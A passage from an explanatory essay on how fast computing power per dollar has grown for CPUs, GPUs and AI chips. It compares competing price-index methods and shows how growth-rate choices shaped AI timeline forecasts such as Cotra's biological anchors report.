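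The index followed the price of each chip from one period to the next. This worked while Intel cut the prices of its older chips whenever better ones came out. Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip from 2000 and 2001 within a year of its introduction, but did so for only about 20% of the chips from 2010 to 2012. Instead, it replaced a chip with a better one at a similar price. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give the example of Intel's i5-6400, which cost $182 in 2015. Its 2017 successor cost the same but ran at 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7. An index that compares each chip only with itself misses that improvement.

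Byrne and colleagues therefore used a hedonic regression, which estimates how price depends on quality. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (0 in the first year, 1 in the second)

The price of a chip with a given score changes by a factor of e^d from the first year to the second. They used only prices from a chip's first four quarters on sale, because Intel might give large customers secret discounts on older chips, or sell few of them at the list price. They also tried other versions, with these yearly falls in price:

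| Method | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| SPEC score, first four quarters | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical features such as clock speed and cores, first four quarters | 41% | 18% | 14% |

By Byrne and colleagues' preferred method, in the second row, prices fell as fast after 2009 as they had before 2004. The method based on technical features shows a large slowdown, but they reject it because it implies that chips hardly improved after 2004, when clock speeds stopped rising, even though benchmark scores kept going up.

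Flamm disagrees. He uses a longer list of features and finds that prices fell by 50% a year between late 2001 and early 2004 but by only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He argues that features such as memory and the number of cores affect the cost of making a chip as well as its speed, so a regression that leaves them out can give the wrong price trend. In his simulation of ten million chips, the price of identical chips fell by $10, but a regression that controlled only for speed gave an estimated fall of $75. The simulation shows that such an error is possible, but the size of the error depends on the numbers Flamm chose.

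Two economists who worked at the Bureau, Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, tested the dispute on Intel's actual prices. The SPEC score that Byrne and colleagues used measures how fast a chip completes one task at a time. A second SPEC score, the rate score, measures how much work it does when it runs many tasks at once. Three Intel chips show the difference:

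| Chip | Cores | Speed score | Rate score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i3-6100 | 2 | 73 | 132 | $117 |
| i7-4790K | 4 | 71 | 183 | $339 |
| i7-5960X | 8 | 72 | 328 | $999 |

By the speed score, the three chips are equally good, although the most expensive costs almost nine times as much as the cheapest.

Sawyer and So repeated the preferred method of Byrne and colleagues for 2009 to 2013 and found a similar fall of 45% a year. With the rate score instead, the fall was 30%, although Byrne and colleagues report that the choice of score made little difference in their data. With both scores and seven technical features, it was 9%. Sawyer and So then ran all 512 combinations of these nine variables. The average fall was 14% a year, and the speed score alone gave the largest fall.

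The average of 512 versions is not strong evidence, because many of them contain nearly the same variables. The version with all nine variables is more convincing, because it includes the benchmark scores that Byrne and colleagues wanted and explains 96% of the variation in prices, compared with 65% for the speed score alone. For the official index, Sawyer and So chose the variables that best predicted the prices of chips left out of the calculation. The resulting index fell about 11% a year from 2009 to 2017, and the Bureau adopted the method in January 2018. The old index had therefore missed part of the fall in prices, but probably a much smaller part than Byrne and colleagues thought.

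All of the studies lack data on hidden discounts. Flamm compared list prices with online shop prices for 163 Intel chips from 2000 to 2010 and found that the relationship between them did not change after 2006. But only about 20% of Intel's processors reached buyers through shops and small computer makers. Large manufacturers negotiated their own prices, and evidence from a European antitrust case shows that Intel gave some of them large discounts before 2006. If these discounts grew after 2010, actual prices fell faster than studies based on list prices could show.

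Computer prices are some evidence against that. If processors were still getting cheaper so quickly, computers should have been too, but the official price index for computers was falling slowly by historical standards. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* quotes Byrne and colleagues calling this a new puzzle. They suspected that the computer index was wrong as well.

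### The price of a given speed and the speed a dollar buys

Even if Byrne and colleagues were right, their result would not contradict a slow trend in price-performance, because they measured the price of a chip with a given speed. In their regressions for 2009 to 2013, b is about 2.6, which means that a chip with twice the score cost about six times as much. Suppose that this year's chips are 20% faster than last year's at the same price:

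- Speed per dollar rises by 20%, a rate of tenfold in 12.6 years.
- The price of last year's speed falls by 1 − 1.2^(−2.6) = 38%, a rate of tenfold in about five years.

The price of a given speed is a suitable measure for an office worker who needs one fast chip. AI developers spread their work over many chips, so speed per dollar is the better measure for them.

Adams and Sawyer's data come close to a direct measure of speed per dollar. Among Intel processors priced between $200 and $299, the average PassMark score rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. It grew by a factor of 3.2 in almost 11 years, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes about 21 years. Processors priced between $300 and $399 improved at the same pace. These averages include older chips still on sale, and the prices are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting them would shorten the 21 years to about 18. Either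 rate is far slower than a tenfold gain every four years.

The slowdown in CPUs seems to have begun before 2009. In Byrne and colleagues' data, speed per chip grew by 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% from 2000 to 2004 and 29% from 2004 to 2013. The average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. At these rates, speed per dollar would have grown tenfold about every 5.8 years between 2000 and 2013. This may overstate the gain, because part of the fall in average price came from a larger share of cheap models in the data.

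Muehlhauser and Rieber's data imply four years for about the same period. If 5.8 years is closer to the truth, the four-year pace had already ended for CPUs in the early 2000s. AI Impacts saw no slowing within its data for 2011 to 2017, as one would expect if the slowdown came earlier.

### What slowed down

AI Impacts' data bear most directly on the narrow claim that single-precision computing power per dollar on consumer GPUs grew slowly in the 2010s. This claim is well supported, since estimates for the best-value cards from different price sources range from 9.8 to 17 years per tenfold gain, and the five-year wait for a new generation of chips is a technical reason for the slow growth.

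GPUs are only one kind of hardware, so they cannot show that progress in computing slowed generally. The evidence for a general slowdown comes from CPUs, whose speed grew more slowly on the same family of benchmarks, and from memory chips. According to a South Korean export price index that Flamm cites, the main type of computer memory got 38% cheaper each year from 2005 to 2011 but 2% more expensive each year from 2011 to 2016. The fall in the price of flash memory slowed from 27% to 13% a year. Progress in computing therefore probably slowed generally, starting in the early 2000s. The size of the slowdown is much less certain, since estimates for CPUs range from about six to more than twenty years per tenfold gain.

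Part of the general slowdown may come from weaker competition rather than slower technological progress. Flamm notes that Intel set out to raise its profit margins from about 2010, when its rival AMD was weak. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warn researchers not to infer the pace of technological progress from chip prices, even over fairly long periods. Buyers pay the higher price whatever the cause, but the cause matters for forecasts because stronger competition could lower margins again but could not restore Dennard scaling.

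The evidence for a slowdown is weakest for AI computing. Many AI researchers moved from CPUs to GPUs from about 2012, and then to half precision and Tensor Cores. A single-precision GPU series leaves out the gain from each move. Estimates for the 2010s that include those gains are much closer to the old pace. In AI Impacts' 2020 study, a tenfold gain in half-precision multiply-adds took 4 to 4.5 years. The estimate for half precision on Nvidia's datacentre chips since 2007 is 6.7 years. Real programs gained less than these peak speeds suggest.

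AI computing thus kept growing quickly in the 2010s because its users switched to different hardware and number formats, while the chips themselves improved more slowly. Once Tensor Cores were standard, AI chips showed the slower pace too, with computing power per dollar rising only modestly from Nvidia's A100 to its GB300.

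## How AI forecasts used the estimates

To predict when a large computation will become affordable, a forecaster has to choose a growth rate for computing power per dollar. Over twenty years, computing power per dollar would grow by a factor of 100,000 if it rose tenfold every four years, but by a factor of only about 46 if it rose tenfold every twelve years.

Suppose that training a certain AI model would cost a thousand times too much in 2026, and that neither the budget nor the amount of computing it needs ever changes. A thousand is three orders of magnitude, so the wait is three times the years per tenfold gain:

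| Years per tenfold gain | Gain over 20 years | Year the training run becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (older records) | 100,000-fold | 2038 |
| 8.3 (doubling every 2.5 years) | 256-fold | 2051 |
| 12 (AI Impacts, 2017) | 46-fold | 2062 |
| 17 (AI Impacts, 2020, market prices) | 15-fold | 2077 |

The choice of growth rate matters more the further a run is from being affordable. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every four years rather than every twelve, a run that is ten times too expensive becomes affordable eight years sooner, and one that is a million times too expensive 48 years sooner.

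In a 2018 analysis of training costs, Ryan Carey used AI Impacts' figures and assumed that computing power per dollar would grow tenfold every 4 to 12 years. According to Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute*, Carey concluded that the rapid growth in computing for the largest training runs could last another 3.5 to 10 years, even if spending on a run could reach 1% of US GDP.

### Cotra's biological anchors

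Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a much more detailed forecast in 2020. Her draft report on "biological anchors" estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She first made six estimates, by analogy with biology, of how many operations such training would take with the methods of 2020. One uses the computing a human brain does during childhood, and another uses all the computing nervous systems did during evolution. Her combined distribution runs from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³.

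The other half of the model estimates what a project can afford in a given year:

effective computing = operations per dollar × dollars spent × efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020

Each of the three factors grows exponentially at first and then levels off. With Cotra's preferred values, the model gives a 46% probability that the necessary computing is affordable by 2050, and 78% by 2100.

Her price measure is the total number of operations a dollar buys, rather than speed per dollar. She started from Nvidia's V100, which rented for about $1 an hour, and assumed that programs reach a third of its peak speed of 125 TFLOPS. That gives 125 × 10¹² × 3,600 / 3, or 1.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per dollar. She assumed that this number would double about every 2.5 years around 2025, or grow tenfold every 8.3 years, and level off after growing by about six orders of magnitude.

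### Why she chose a faster rate than the recent one

Cotra chose a growth rate between Moore's law and the slower trend of about 2008 to 2018. She described Moore's law as a doubling every one to two years, which had fitted reasonably well until the mid-2000s. She put the later trend at a doubling every three to four years, or a tenfold gain every 10 to 13 years.

This slower trend agrees with AI Impacts' estimates of 10 to 16 years in 2017 and 12.5 years for launch prices in 2020. The agreement does not prove that she took it from there. Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* attributes a very similar figure, a halving of prices every 3.5 years over the previous decade, to Median Group. (The group's own weighted fit had given 1.5 years.)

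Cotra thought the recent trend was more informative than older data, other things being equal, and that it probably reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change in the type of hardware, so she did not want to extrapolate from ten years of slow growth to a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a large improvement on the V100, which suggested a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

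In an appendix, she checked the rate by listing improvements she could foresee over about twenty years. Heim summarises them:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Research costs spread over longer-lived designs | 2 |
| Lower sale prices once designs change more slowly | 2 |
| Economies of scale and closer optimisation | 2 |
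| All together | 144 |

A 144-fold gain in twenty years is a tenfold gain every 9.3 years, slightly slower than Cotra's main assumption. Without the factor for deep-learning chips, the gain is 24-fold, or tenfold every 14.5 years, which is inside AI Impacts' range for single precision. Cotra's optimism about hardware thus depended largely on specialisation. Within five to ten years, she expected a threefold gain from moving data more efficiently within and between chips and a twofold gain from 8-bit arithmetic, neither of which would appear in a record of single-precision speed.

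Barnett found Cotra's reasons weak. He thought it hard to imagine that engineers would suddenly find a way to make faster progress after a decade of slowdown, and gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. A reader replied that Cotra's forecast depended on the price of computing for large AI training runs, which could fall faster than the general price of computing because of specialised chips, better networking and shorter number formats. Cotra's appendix makes the same distinction, which answers much of Barnett's objection for the 2020s but less of it for later decades, because specialisation brings a one-time gain.

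Barnett's other criticism, which holds whatever the right rate is, was that Cotra entered a single number for each growth rate. Her final probabilities therefore left out her uncertainty about hardware prices, spending and algorithms. Including it would have made both very early and very late dates more likely.

### Her rate compared with later measurements

Epoch AI estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all GPUs, which it described as very well in line with Cotra's 2.5 years. The match is partly luck, because Epoch AI used peak single-precision speed, whereas Cotra's figure was for the computing that AI training actually gets.

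Cotra assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years, or growth of 32% a year, and recent estimates for AI chips are somewhat higher. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of AI training, uses an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 39%. But the gain from the A100 to the GB300 was slower than Cotra assumed, even with the 4-bit speed included. Her 2.5 years is therefore still a reasonable middle estimate, and it fits AI hardware much better than a tenfold gain every twelve years would have.

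Cotra's later revisions did not change the rate. In 2022 she raised the starting point instead, for reasons that Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes:

- The A100 gave two to three times as much computing per dollar as the V100.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used.
- Programs had come to reach about half of peak speed instead of a third.

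If the first two corrections are 2.5 each, these corrections multiply to 9.4, which equals eight years of progress at her own growth rate. A correct growth rate helps little if the starting price is wrong by a factor of ten, and AI Impacts' snapshots of GPU prices had differed by at least that much.

The revised starting point may have been too high. She used it to forecast 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar for 2025, up from about 4 × 10¹⁷ in the original report. In October 2025, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour. With the card running at half its peak half-precision speed, a dollar bought about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is between her two forecasts. Buying the card for $26,000 and using it for three years at that speed gives 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, excluding the server and electricity.

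Hadshar reached a different conclusion in 2023, when an Epoch AI estimate suggested that prices were already lower than Cotra's revised forecast. Estimates of computing power per dollar that use peak speed and the price of the card alone can easily be several times higher than those that use rental prices and the speed of real programs.

In 2022, Cotra also moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. The lower starting price of computing contributed, but the main reason was that she now thought AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would soon develop the remaining capabilities.

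### Forecasters who expected slower progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows how a slower rate affects Cotra's model. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, asked for the lowest price of a GFLOPS on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. About thirty superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, answered. Their median answers imply that the price halves every 4.1 years, which is a tenfold gain in computing power per dollar every 13.6 years.

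AI Impacts' work seems to have influenced the teams' forecasts. One team wrote that the recent trend was slower than the long-run one, and that prices might return to falling by a factor of ten "every 8 or 4 years", the two past rates in AI Impacts' 2017 study. According to one team's summary, many members had also relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted future prices that were higher than those already available.

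With the superforecasters' medians as inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20% probability of affordable computing by 2050, instead of 46%, and a median date for transformative AI of about 2090. Slower hardware progress is only part of the reason. Between 2025 and 2040, computing per dollar and spending on the largest run both grow 64-fold at Cotra's rates. At the superforecasters' rates, computing per dollar grows 13-fold and spending only 3.4-fold. The superforecasters also expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025.

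### Hardware prices beside spending and algorithms

In Cotra's model, cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms contributed about equally to growth in effective computing. Hardware prices halved every 2.5 years, spending doubled every 2.5 years, and algorithms halved the computing needed every 2 to 3.5 years. If all three had a doubling time of 2.5 years, effective computing would take 33 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the increase her forecast required. If price-performance instead grew tenfold every twelve years, it would take 37 years. These figures are rough because spending in her model jumps before 2025 and slows after 2040, but the slowdown AI Impacts reported would probably have moved her median by years rather than decades.

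Some critics, including the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's whole report depended on the assumption that Moore's law continues. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra was close on hardware prices and spending, and that her important error was about algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured figure was 200%.

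Her main source for algorithms was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise directly for it. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, so her adjustment was in the wrong direction.

She underestimated progress in algorithms by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. The difference between a tenfold gain in computing power per dollar every four years and one every twelve is only 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. With the measured rates, a 2023 successor to her model puts artificial general intelligence in 2030 instead of 2043.

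Recent growth rates show how small the contribution of hardware prices has become:

| Source of growth | Growth a year | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49-fold | 0.17 |
| Spending on a training run | 3.5-fold | 0.54 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | 0.48 |

The first two rates come from Epoch AI, and together they roughly account for the fivefold yearly growth it finds in the computing used to train leading language models. Astral Codex Ten reports the rate for algorithms from Epoch AI's data. Hardware prices account for about a seventh of the total.

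These rates greatly change the worked example. The table gives the wait, in years, for the training run that is a thousand times too expensive:

| What grows besides price-performance | Tenfold gain every 4 years | Every 8.3 years | Every 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 25 | 36 |
| Algorithms | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Algorithms and spending | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Switching between AI Impacts' old and new growth rates for computing power per dollar shifts the forecast date by 24 years if the budget and algorithms stay fixed, but by about four months if the budget also grows and algorithms improve.

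How much better hardware price-performance contributes to growth in AI computing power depends on how one measures spending. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019, much more slowly than the cost of training runs. At that rate, better price-performance accounts for more than a third of the growth in a leading cluster's computing power. The cost of the single most expensive system has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year, from $200 million for the June 2022 leader to over $7 billion for the June 2025 leader.

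Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. Cotra capped the cost of a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, based on comparisons with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. For the United States, that is about $300 billion, or about 40 times the hardware cost of the 2025 system. Hardware spending would reach that level in about 2028 if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, or in about 2031 if it grew 1.9-fold a year.

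Price-performance will matter more once spending levels off. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. If budgets stayed constant, growth would fall to 1.39-fold a year, based on the 39% yearly gain in price-performance that the essay cites. Better algorithms would still bring advances in AI sooner, but researchers find them partly by running large experiments, so slower hardware progress could also slow algorithmic progress.
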